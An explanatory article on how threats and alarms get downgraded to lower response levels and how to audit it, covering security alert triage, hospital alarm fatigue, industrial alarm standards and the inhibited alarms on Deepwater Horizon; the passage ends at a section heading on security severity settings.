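# How threats are reclassified to a lower response level, and how to audit it

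## How a severity label decides the response

Hospitals, ambulance services, police forces, engineers and computer security teams receive too many warnings to respond to them all in the same way, so they sort them into levels. Each level requires someone to act within a set time. When they lower a warning's level, they also reduce the required response, whether or not the danger has changed. Most downgrades are routine and correct, but some hide a danger that someone should have dealt with, and outsiders can't always tell the difference.

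In an invented example, a company's monitoring software raises an alert at 02:10 on a Sunday. Someone has logged in to a payroll clerk's account from a country where the company has no staff and copied 4,000 personnel files. The company uses four severity labels.

| Label | Response must start within | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 15 minutes | On-call analyst cuts the affected system off the network and phones the head of security |
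| High | 1 hour | On-call analyst locks the account, saves the login records and tells the account holder's manager |
| Medium | Next working day | An analyst reads the alert and calls the account holder |
| Low | 30 days | An analyst reads the alert if the queue allows; software closes it on day 30 |

If the label is high, an analyst gets up, locks the account by 03:10, saves the records and tells the payroll manager. If someone changes the label to low, the account stays open and whoever is using it can keep copying. The manager isn't told, so can't point out that the clerk was in the office on Friday. If the company keeps login records for only 14 days and the downgrade delays the analyst's review until day 20, the records that might have shown the downgrade was a mistake will be gone.

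A threat's severity label is the category that a person or system gives it. The required response is what the rules oblige someone to do about a threat with that label, and how fast. In industrial plants, the ISA-18.2 standard includes this link in its definition of an alarm. Process Online's *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* explains that a signal counts as an alarm under the standard only if the condition behind it requires a response.

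A downgrade is any change that leaves a threat with a weaker required response than it had. The term doesn't imply that anyone did something wrong. Drift is a gradual lowering of labels that nobody decided on as a whole. For example, the company might raise its threshold for a high label from 1,000 copied files to 1,500, then 2,500, then 5,000, each time for a reason that seemed fair.

Two more terms come from triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Undertriage means giving a threat a lower label than the facts known at the time warranted, and overtriage means giving it a higher one. Those facts are hard to recover, so medical studies often measure something slightly different. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, a study of patients in Brazil, counted patients as undertriaged when the nurse's label on arrival was lower than the physician's label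 at the end of the visit. Under one definition in *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, a study of Swedish and Norwegian trauma records, a severely injured patient who goes to a lower-level hospital is undertriaged. Researchers can count both from records, but a patient who arrives with a mild headache and normal readings, and collapses an hour later, may count as undertriaged on the Brazilian measure even though the nurse made no error. To judge the nurse's decision, an auditor has to reconstruct what the nurse could see at the time.

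Undertriage also needs no downgrade. A case can start too low and stay there.

### Four places where the lowering can happen

Reclassification is most visible when someone changes the label on a single case. For example, an analyst opens a payroll alert and changes its severity from high to low. That change has an old value, a new value and a person who made it.

A company can also lower severity by changing the rule that labels all future alarms. If it now reserves the high label for more than 5,000 copied files, the payroll alert, with 4,000, arrives labeled low. Searching the case history for lowered labels won't reveal this, because nobody changed the label after the alert arrived. Suppression goes further, with a rule that keeps an alarm from showing or sounding at all, for a time or under set conditions.

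Some hazards, such as software flaws, are already known, so they are listed in a register with a standing classification instead of raising an alarm. That classification can also be lowered. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to set repair deadlines by four facts: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. Deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, and the mildest flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, the deadline changes when the facts change, so an agency that takes a system off the internet may get more time. For some urgent flaws, the agency must also check whether an attacker has already got in. If a flaw is moved out of that group,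 the agency no longer has to make this check or meet the short deadline.

The last place a threat can be downgraded is the scale itself, or the response attached to it. English ambulance services sort calls into four categories. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* gives the standards as an average of 7 minutes for Category 1 (life-threatening), an average of 18 minutes for Category 2 (emergencies such as strokes and heart attacks), and 120 and 180 minutes for nine in ten calls in Categories 3 and 4. For 2023/24 the health service set an easier Category 2 target of 30 minutes, which it kept for the next two years. The target for a stroke was now 12 minutes longer, but a stroke was still correctly labelled Category 2, so a review of the labels on individual calls would not have revealed the change.

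NHS Providers (2026), the membership body for health service trusts, describes the 30-minute target as a temporary adjustment. There is a case for it, because the average Category 2 wait had reached 1 hour 33 minutes in December 2022, and an unachievable target may not motivate anyone. But whether the same performance counts as a success depends on the target. NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) puts the Category 2 average for May 2026 at 29 minutes 13 seconds. That would have met the previous year's 30-minute target, but it misses the 25 minutes that NHS Providers lists for 2026/27 and is well above the 18 minutes due to return in 2028/29.

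### Why most alarms deserve a lower label

Suppose a detector reads 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are real threats. It catches 99% of the threats, which makes 99 true alarms. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 events, which makes 9,999 false ones. Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or one in 102. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer from the rates alone:

P(threat given alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

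Most people guess far higher because they focus on the 99% and forget how rare the threats are. This is the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through the same proportions for a medical test, then considered a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real, so false alarms matter much more than misses. Axelsson expected that if few alarms were real, the security officer would learn to ignore them all, which is known as alarm fatigue. In 2022, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* described the problem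 as ongoing.

So a person or program has to lower the label on nearly all of those 10,098 alarms, and will be right to do so. But an analyst who closed every alarm unread would also be correct 99% of the time, and would miss all 99 threats. For an auditor, a high share of correct downgrades is therefore very weak evidence of care.

Emergency medicine builds the same expectation into its standards. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* reports that the American College of Surgeons has suggested trauma services can accept 5% undertriage but 25–35% overtriage. Doctors with quick access to scans can label a patient high first and downgrade once the scan is clear. General emergency departments, which see a much wider mix of patients, have trouble even with the first label. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million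 adult visits to 21 US hospitals. It estimated that about a third were labeled too high or too low, and that the labels identified only 66% of critically ill patients.

### When a response pays

A one-in-102 chance can still be worth acting on. The usual rule is that a response pays when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the threat is real, H is the harm the response would avoid and C is what the response costs. Put differently, act when p exceeds C/H. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd. Six villagers lose an hour's work at $10 each, so C is $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so H is $600. The boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf at least 10% likely, and up to nine in ten of his shouts may then be false without his having done anything wrong. Medicine has its own version, the threshold model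 of Pauker and Kassirer: as *The threshold model revisited* sets it out, a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and waiting have equal expected value.

In the detector example, a $100 check is worth it if catching a real threat avoids more than $10,200 of harm, as it probably does when 4,000 personnel files are stolen. The rule can also compare two labels. Moving an alert from high to low is right when p times the extra harm that the stronger response would avoid is less than its extra cost. It is often better to give every alarm a cheap first check, and the expensive response only to those that still look real, than to give every alarm the expensive response or ignore them all.

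The response can depend on how p, the probability of a real threat, is calculated. Suppose one program puts it at 0.3 and another at 0.8. Averaging gives 0.55, while multiplying the odds gives 0.63. If the burden of responding is 0.6 of the harm it would avoid, the averaged alert gets no response and the other one does. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that each formula is correct under its own conditions. Averaging with equal weights is correct when one of two equally likely readings of the situation applies and each number is the probability under one reading. Multiplying odds is correct when the two numbers rest on independent evidence and both start from a prior probability of one half. A programmer who swaps one formula for the other can downgrade a whole class of alerts even though nobody has learned anything new about the threats.

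The simple rule also assumes that people respond when told to. Roulston and Smith instead let compliance fall as false alarms rise. In their simplest model, where responding costs little compared with the loss, the best threshold for a warning is about 58%. That is far above C/H and close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. Raising a threshold downgrades every future alarm that falls below it, and in this model that reduces total harm. This is the best argument for labelling fewer things as urgent, but the saving falls below 5% when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, because hardly any warnings remain that they would heed. Axelsson's security officer seems to be in roughly that position.

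The rule minimises average loss, but an organisation may care more about avoiding ruin. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, modelled a month of daily warnings for a hazard that strikes about one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss was lowest when the system gave false alarms on 8% of the safe days, while the loss in an unusually bad month was lowest at 23%. On these numbers, a team whose worst case is catastrophic should accept nearly three times as many false alarms as a team that cares only about its average loss.

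### Justified and wrongful downgrades

New evidence about the threat justifies a downgrade, such as the payroll clerk confirming the trip by phone or an engineer disconnecting the vulnerable server. A downgrade is wrongful when the threat appears unchanged and the reason is some other pressure, such as a long queue, a target about to be missed or the prospect of a bad headline. A wrongful downgrade may still produce the right label by luck, and an honest analyst with good evidence may still choose the wrong one. An audit therefore has to check separately whether the label fitted the facts and whether the reason for it was proper.

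Workload is a difficult case because C in the cost rule is real. An analyst who spends an hour on one alert has one less hour for others. But a shortage of analysts doesn't make the stolen files less dangerous. The company can acknowledge the shortage by keeping the label at high and recording that it can no longer respond within the hour. If it relabels the alert as low instead, its records will show fewer serious alerts than it received.

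Real organisations mix the two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public database of software flaws and used to add details, such as severity scores, to all of them. In April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that flaws outside certain criteria would go into a "lowest priority" class with no scheduled analysis, along with most of its old backlog. It said it was doing this because of workload, as submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It also argued that the flaws left out generally pose less systemic danger, but conceded that the criteria might miss some high-impact ones. Anyone can email NIST to ask for a particular flaw to go back in the queue. Because NIST published its criteria and reasons, outsiders can dispute where it drew the line.

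CISA's directive relies more on evidence, since all four of its questions concern the flaw or the system that contains it. It still lowers the response to many flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to come up often, so the 1% figure may not apply elsewhere.

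It is easy to record the old and new labels, the time of the change, who made it, the stated reason and the evidence for it, but the motive is much harder to establish. Suppose the analyst on the payroll alert changed high to low at 03:05, five minutes before the deadline. The analyst may have just found the clerk's travel booking, or may have wanted to avoid a missed deadline that would count against the shift. The entry would look the same in both cases, and a month later the analyst may sincerely remember the better reason.

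Rules can require that evidence in advance. From 7 December 2026, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government, requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the provider has evidence that they cannot. A provider therefore needs evidence to use the milder classification, whatever its motive.

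## Alarm fatigue and lowered alarm settings in hospitals and industrial plants

A nurse can respond to an alarm less urgently than the rules require without changing its assigned priority. If a monitor has sounded forty needless alarms in a night, the nurse may finish another job before checking the next one. After enough nights like that, someone widens the limits that trigger the alarm, lowers its priority or silences it. The new setting may be sensible, and may even restore the faster response, because staff hear fewer alarms and believe more of them. But it can also cause staff to miss a patient who needs help.

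Some researchers measure alarm fatigue by timing how long staff take to respond after many needless alarms, and others by asking staff how they feel about alarms. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues noted in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025) that the field had no agreed definition, and set out to propose one.

### How few alarms need action

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm on 77 intensive care beds at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. There were 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two of these beds would have had almost sixteen audible alarms an hour on average. Under the industrial standard ISA-18.2, about six alarms an hour per operator is acceptable and about twelve is the most an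 operator can manage.

Four nurse scientists then graded 12,671 alarms for six dangerous heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 5,725 of those alarms, because the heart's electrical signal was too weak in most of the monitor's leads for the software to count the beats. The 88.8% figure is therefore unreliable for a typical patient. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

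The share of false alarms varied widely by type. Only 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were false, compared with 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a very slow rhythm from the heart's lower chambers. A nurse who distrusts all alarms equally will greatly underestimate how often ventricular fibrillation alarms are real.

A true alarm may also need no action. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, the monitors raised about 3,500 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that starts in the lower chambers, and 168 of them were true. Guidelines advise against drug treatment for episodes shorter than 30 seconds, and only 12 of the true alarms were for episodes that lasted that long. All 12 were life-threatening, and they came from six patients. Roughly one alarm in 300 was both real and long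 enough to treat, which is worse odds than in the detector example in the previous section.

### Slower responses

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, filmed 36 nurses at work for 210 hours and judged from the video whether each alarm required action. No action was needed for 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ward. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

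Nurses may respond more slowly after a run of alarms because they are busier, so the video doesn't prove that the needless alarms caused the delay. A slower response also isn't always a mistake. Under the cost rule, a nurse who has learned that 99 in 100 ward alarms need no action may be right to finish giving another patient's medicine first, even though the one alarm that does need action sounds the same as the rest.

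Staff take much longer to confirm alarms labelled low-severity. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. The median time before staff confirmed an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones, and a quarter of the low-severity alarms waited nearly 15 minutes or longer. An additional 100 alarms an hour was associated with an estimated increase in waiting time of less than one second for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones.

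Staff can confirm an alarm without treating the patient, and they may already be beside the patients who set off high-severity alarms. Still, a hospital that lowers an alarm from high to low severity should expect staff to take longer to respond, with the largest increase on the busiest nights.

Some quick responses to alarms are ineffective. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, counted a response as ineffective if the nurse delayed it, ignored the alarm, or silenced or switched it off without looking for the cause. By that measure, 61% of responses were ineffective before the nurses had a training manual and 53% were afterwards. If a log had recorded only how quickly someone pressed the silence button, many of these ineffective responses would have counted as good.

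### From false alarms to a silent monitor

*Harm From Alarm Fatigue* (Pelter and Drew, 2015) describes a 54-year-old man who was admitted to hospital with chest pain and treated for a heart attack. Overnight his monitor kept warning of "low voltage" and "asystole", which means no heartbeat. The nurse checked him several times and found him well. The doctor on duty looked at the patient and the alarms and wasn't worried. Both thought the monitor was misreading the signal, and they were right. They then silenced all his alarms. Nobody checked him for about four hours, and when the nurse came to take his morning readings, he had been dead for some time.

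The nurse and the doctor had good evidence for distrusting the asystole alarm, but it had no bearing on whether a man who had just had a heart attack might develop a fatal rhythm. The monitor would probably have caught that rhythm with its alarms on. Pelter and Drew say the staff should have looked for a lead with a stronger signal, which might have stopped the false alarms and left the real ones working.

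A better-known death, at Massachusetts General Hospital in January 2010, fits the sequence less well than its reputation suggests. An 89-year-old man died after his heart slowed over about 20 minutes and stopped. Ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the beeps at the central station or seeing the warnings on three hallway signs, according to The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010). Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. A separate crisis alarm on his monitor was off. The hospital later settled with the family for $850,000, according to CBS News' *Mass. General Settles 'Alarm Fatigue' Death Lawsuit*.

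Nurses who can't recall an alarm may have tuned it out or may never have heard it. Kowalczyk (2010), in *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem*, reported that the hospital's investigation found that staff can't always hear alarms on a very busy unit. Managers also didn't know why the crisis alarm was off. They doubted that anyone had switched it off out of annoyance, but thought someone might have used the switch during an earlier crisis, believing it would only pause the alarm. Within a day of the death, the hospital disabled the off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors, which prevented this kind of downgrade without requiring the hospital to find out who had turned the alarm off.

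A loose cable or a flat battery can stop a monitor from raising any other alarm, but a low alarm level for these faults is easy to defend because neither hurts anyone directly. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in 2007, nurses did not respond to a lower-level alarm about an unknown mechanical problem (Massachusetts Nurses Association, 2011). The problem also kept the crisis alarm from sounding, and the patient's heart stopped. At St. Elizabeth's Medical Center in 2009, a monitor with a loose cable beeped repeatedly at a low pitch while a patient stopped breathing. State investigators found that staff there felt little urgency about alarms below the top level (Kowalczyk, 2011).

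When the signal was noisy, the San Francisco monitors first showed a silent text message. If the noise continued, they stopped checking for dangerous heart rhythms and sounded a warning. Arguably, an alarm about a monitor fault should carry the same label as the most serious alarm that the fault can block.

Often nobody can say who lowered an alarm setting. A patient at New England Sinai Hospital died in 2008 after a monitor lead fell off his chest. Nurses did not hear the alarm because the volume was low. The hospital's investigators never discovered who had turned it down, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *State reports detail 11 patient deaths linked to alarm fatigue in Massachusetts*.

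### Changing the defaults on purpose

Hospitals can cut alarms more carefully by changing the default settings on their monitors. The San Francisco hospital's monitors used four alarm levels: crisis (three beeps, repeating), warning (two beeps), advisory (one beep) and message (silent text). The hospital had already changed the manufacturer's levels for seven of 16 rhythm alarms, raising five and lowering two.

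| Alarm | Manufacturer's default | Hospital's default | Share of alarms false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular bradycardia | Crisis | Warning | 96.7% |
| Three to five fast ventricular beats in a row | Crisis | Advisory | Not graded |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Message | Warning | 94.8% |
| Pause of three seconds | Message | Warning | 87.7% |
| Atrial fibrillation | Message | Advisory | Not graded |

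Accelerated ventricular rhythm, a moderately paced rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart, is a good candidate for moving back down to a lower alarm level. It produced 4,361 audible alarms in the month, and according to guidelines it needs no treatment. Drew and colleagues found that none of those alarms coincided with a cardiac or respiratory arrest call. This evidence about the danger would justify the downgrade, although the change would remove only about 1% of audible alarms.

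Adjusting the settings for individual patients can prevent far more alarms. One patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, had a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's limit of 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have turned the atrial fibrillation alarm into a silent message and raised the heart-rate limit to 150, but did not. Most hospitals in Israel have let only doctors set these limits. If nurses may silence an alarm but not adjust its limit, the easiest way for them to get relief is to silence it. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) studied a change that gave nurses more authority in two Israeli intensive care units.

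*Novel approach to cardiac alarm management on telemetry units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) found that most of the alarm noise on one Boston Medical Center ward came from warnings for slow heart rates, fast heart rates and rates outside the set limits. These warnings reset themselves once the reading returned to normal, so nurses had learned to wait them out. The hospital raised them to crisis level, so a nurse had to check the patient's reading and act each time. It also widened the limits to 45 and 130 beats a minute, so slightly slow or fast rates no longer set off an alarm. After both changes, audible alarms on the ward fell by 89%.

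The team looked for harm from missed heart events and found none, and emergency calls for cardiac arrest fell by half. This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because the trial compared a single ward before and after the change, and the hospital also retrained staff and recalibrated equipment, as America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014) describes. Serious missed events are also rare enough that a short trial could easily have none by chance. As a rough rule, if no patient out of n is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/n. If none of 300 patients were harmed, for example, the new settings could still be harming one patient in 100.

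Elsewhere, the gains were smaller or did not solve the problem. Johns Hopkins Hospital cut alarms on one unit from 300 to 100 per patient per day, but a specialist there points out in the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *'Alarm fatigue' a factor in 2nd death* that a nurse with three patients still had 300. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that a pilot project in a transplant and cardiac unit was not enough to improve alarm fatigue. The project widened some limits, tightened others, added delays, disabled a few alarms and included retraining.

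Repeated adjustments can gradually make alarms less sensitive. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* lists the changes that one medical intensive care unit had made before the study began. In July 2014 it turned off the alarm sound for extra heartbeats. In February 2016 it lowered the limit for blood oxygen from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay before the alarm sounded from 10 seconds to 15. Each change is defensible, but together the 2016 changes mean that a patient whose oxygen stays at 89% never sets off the alarm, and neither does one who drops to 80% for 12 seconds at a time. A falling alarm count can't show whether this matters, because that depends on how many patients have such readings and what happens to them next.

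Research in 2025 and 2026 still relies on measures of staff. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, compared alarm management and fatigue scores between 62 nurses who received a reminder tool and 53 who did not. Both measures are useful, but neither can identify a patient who was harmed because an alarm did not sound. *The Relationship Between Alarm Fatigue and Medical Error Tendency*, a 2025 survey of 250 intensive care nurses, describes reducing the number of alarms as the main strategy and concludes that no strategic solution has yet been found.

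### How a plant sets an alarm's priority

Refineries, chemical works and power stations have more formal rules for changing alarms than most hospitals. The main documents are ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, which builds on it, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. All three call for a team to review the alarms one at a time. The team sets each alarm's priority based on what will happen if the operator does nothing and how long the operator has to prevent it. Each company draws up its own grid for this, and a simple one might look like this.

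| If the operator does nothing | More than 30 minutes to act | 10 to 30 minutes | Less than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: spoiled product | Low | Low | Medium |
| Major: damaged equipment or a spill inside the site | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe: injury or a release beyond the site | Medium | High | High |

Suppose a solvent tank overflows at 100 cubic metres and fills at 1 cubic metre a minute. An alarm at 85 cubic metres gives the operator 15 minutes before the tank overflows. The overflow would stay inside the site, so the consequence is rated major and the alarm gets a medium priority.

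Suppose normal filling often reaches 86 cubic metres, setting off the alarm needlessly. The team raises the set point, the level at which the alarm sounds, to 92. This stops the nuisance alarms but leaves the operator only 8 minutes to respond, so the alarm should now be high priority on the same grid. If the team leaves it at medium, it weakens the response twice, by delaying the alarm and by giving it too low a priority for the time left. If the operator needs 10 minutes to reach the valve and close it, 8 minutes is too short at any priority, and the plant should keep the earlier alarm or install an automatic cut-off.

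Raising a set point can also hide a real hazard. Fitzpatrick's *Alarm management life cycle* gives the example of a hydrogen sulphide detector that alarms so regularly that someone raises its set point. The brief spikes that seem a nuisance may come from a faulty sampling procedure that releases a little of the poisonous gas each time.

Another weakness of the grid is that an alarm's priority depends on equipment elsewhere in the plant. Teams usually assess the consequence on the assumption that the plant's other protections will work, which is reasonable because otherwise almost any alarm leads on paper to a fire. But if someone later bypasses the automatic cut-off on the solvent tank, the alarm's priority should rise, and it may not occur to anyone to review it.

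### Whether target shares push labels down

EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 suggest that, where a plant uses three alarm priorities, about 80% of its alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If 40% of alarms are high priority, an operator facing a screen full of them can't use the label to decide where to look first.

But a target share also gives the team an incentive to change ratings or add alarms just to meet it. Suppose a plant has 2,000 alarms and its grid rates 160 of them, or 8%, as high priority. The team could reach 5% by lowering 60 of them. The easiest way is to go back through the grid and decide that some consequences are major rather than severe, or that the operator has 12 minutes to respond rather than 9. The team could also keep all 160 and add 1,200 low-priority alarms, which would meet the target exactly but make the operator's job worse.

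The shares are guidance, so a plant with an unusually dangerous process can keep its 8% and explain why. It is unclear how often teams lower labels to meet the figure, but a reviewer can check when the estimates of consequence and time were changed. If that happened after someone had counted the shares, and nothing in the plant had changed, the team probably changed the estimates to meet the target.

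### Shelved, suppressed and out-of-service alarms

The standards recognise three ways to suppress an alarm without deleting it. An operator can shelve it, which hides it for a limited time. Engineers can write logic that hides it under set conditions, such as hiding a pump's low-flow alarm while the pump is switched off. This is called suppression by design. Maintenance staff can also take an alarm out of service because the sensor has broken or they need to work on it.

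Management of change is the formal review a plant carries out before it alters something that matters to safety. Someone records the change and the reason for it, people with the right expertise assess it, and a named person approves it. The plant then tests the change, updates its records and tells the operators. The review applies differently to each of the three.

| | Who or what starts it | What ends it | Where management of change comes in |
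|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | An operator, for one alarm | A timer, or the operator | The plant approves the rules beforehand: who may shelve which alarms, and for how long |
| Suppression by design | Control software, when the plant enters a set condition | The same software, when the condition ends | Engineers review and test the logic before use, and again whenever they alter it |
| Out of service | Maintenance staff, with authorisation | A person who returns the alarm to service | Someone authorises each removal and considers a substitute safeguard; permanent removal needs a full review |

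Permanent changes to a set point or priority need a full review too. Shelving gets less review because an operator handling a process upset can't wait for a committee, and because a timer restores the alarm, which limits the harm. If the operator shelves the same alarm again at the start of every shift, the timer no longer provides that protection, and after a month the plant has in effect removed the alarm without anyone deciding to.

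Out-of-service alarms carry a similar risk because someone has to remember to return them to service. Fitzpatrick warns that the system becomes less effective when maintenance staff move alarms in and out of service without structured expectations and schedules. ISA-18.2 also lets a company designate some alarms, such as those that protect life, as "highly managed", which means they need more documentation and administration than other alarms.

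The cost of quiet time is easy to work out for an alarm that a safety study relies on. Suppose the study assumes that the alarm and the operator together fail to stop an accident one time in ten. If the alarm is shelved or out of service for a fraction s of the time, and the hazard is equally likely at any moment, the real chance of failure is

s + (1 − s) × 0.1

At s = 20% this comes to 0.28, nearly three times the value assumed in the study. The alarm's priority would still be listed as high in the alarm database. For such alarms, Fitzpatrick recommends monitoring how long they spend shelved and out of service, as well as how often they sound.

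She also describes a common pattern in which plants improve their alarms and then gradually lose the benefit, mostly because the plant process keeps changing. Plants also create "fast track" versions of management of change, which is understandable when a full review takes weeks and an alarm is going off every few minutes. But she argues that if people can bypass management of change altogether, it becomes difficult to keep the alarm system sound.

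### The inhibited alarm on Deepwater Horizon

Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, owned by Transocean and working for BP. On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst up the well onto the deck, and two explosions followed, killing eleven people.

Three months later Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the crew kept part of the alarm system "inhibited". When an inhibited detector found gas, the control panel would show it but no alarm would sound, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011). The Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010) reports that Williams had discovered the setting about a year before and was told that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. He said he had complained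 repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion.

As Williams described it, this downgrade was made because of alarm fatigue, or to prevent it, and had lasted about a year. It wasn't shelving, because it had no timer, and it wasn't suppression by design in the usual sense, because the setting didn't depend on whether gas was likely. It was meant to avoid waking sleeping crew, who most needed a loud alarm.

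Transocean disputed nearly all of this. It told the Los Angeles Times that the rig's hundreds of fire and gas alarms were tested, in good condition, not bypassed and monitored from the bridge, and that a person there sounded the general alarm when conditions called for it. It added that repeated false alarms make a rig less safe. An inspection report from that April, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, found no gas detectors inhibited except those being serviced, but it doesn't show what settings the crew used at night in the months before. The Coast Guard cites an audit for BP in September 2009 that found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. The audit also found that a control panel near the drill floor showed several faults and an override, and that the drillers on duty didn't know about them.

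Even if Williams was right about the settings, it isn't clear how much difference they made. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* (2011), a rebuttal that the trade site wrote with confidential help from employees of Transocean and others, objects that inhibited detectors still worked and showed on the bridge but didn't set off the general alarm. The Coast Guard's report says that the crew had to sound the general alarm by hand. If that was always so, inhibiting the detectors removed little more than local noise. But if the system could have sounded the general alarm automatically, the setting meant that a person had to notice the panel, interpret it and decide whether to sound the alarm.

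The rig's procedure required the officer on watch to sound the general alarm once two gas detectors had gone off. On the night of the accident, several went off and she acknowledged them, but nobody sounded the general alarm until the explosions. "It was a lot to take in," she told investigators. The detectors that weren't inhibited worked, but the response still failed. Accounts differ on who finally pressed the button. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Mobile Offshore Drilling Units* (2012) names the officer on watch, but Insurance Journal (2013) reports that a lawyer at a 2013 trial asked another officer, Young, why he had been the one to press it.

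A second bypass on the rig had lasted longer. The control panel for the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal the well, stood in a cabin by the drill floor. The panel was supposed to cut its own power if it lost the air pressure that kept gas out. Opening the doors kept triggering this shutdown, so the crew left the feature in bypass. A colleague told Williams that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same. A former Transocean engineer quoted by gCaptain denied the claim about the fleet and said that crews used bypass mainly for maintenance. If the five-year figure is right, this was an out-of-service safeguard that nobody had restored.

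It is doubtful that any of these settings caused deaths. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council concluded that once the crew had lost control of the well, the amount of gas made ignition "all but inevitable", and Transocean concluded in its own investigation that it was inevitable, as MarineLink reports. The Coast Guard thought that shutting down the engines as soon as the detectors found gas might have avoided or delayed the explosions in the engine area. But stopping the engines could have let the rig drift off the well, and the officer on watch had no training or procedure for doing it, which explains the failure to shut them down better than a silenced alarm does.

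An earlier general alarm could have helped people only in the few minutes before the first explosion. Seven of the dead were last seen on or near the drill floor, where they could see the blowout. The other four were in the mud pump room, and a warning might have helped them if it had come soon enough. It might also have spared some of the injured. Several of them were in the living quarters, where nobody reported smelling gas before the blast.

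## Severity rules and automated triage in cybersecurity

A security operations centre is a team of analysts who watch a company's computers for attacks. An alert usually passes through several layers of software before an analyst sees it, and a setting in any layer can lower its severity label or remove it from the queue. The payroll alert, about someone abroad copying 4,000 personnel files from a clerk's account, could be stopped from getting a response at any of five points.

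| Step | Who can weaken the response | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rule | The engineer who sets its threshold | The software raises no alert |
| Severity label | An administrator, or the vendor that sets the defaults | Nobody gets an email or a ticket |
| Suppression rule | An administrator | The alert goes to an archive instead of the queue |
| Triage | An analyst or an AI system | Nobody investigates further |
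| Ticket | Whoever writes the automation rules | Software closes the case before anyone has dealt with it |

Engineers often write detection rules broadly to catch anything suspicious and leave the sorting until later. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rules also fire repeatedly on legitimate activity. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. That is one in 10,000, about a hundred times rarer than in the detector example, where one alarm in 102 was real. Analysts cope by skimming for high severity labels and writing blanket suppression rules, so an alert with a low label may go unread even if someone is supposed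 to read it.

### Severity settings that stop the ticket

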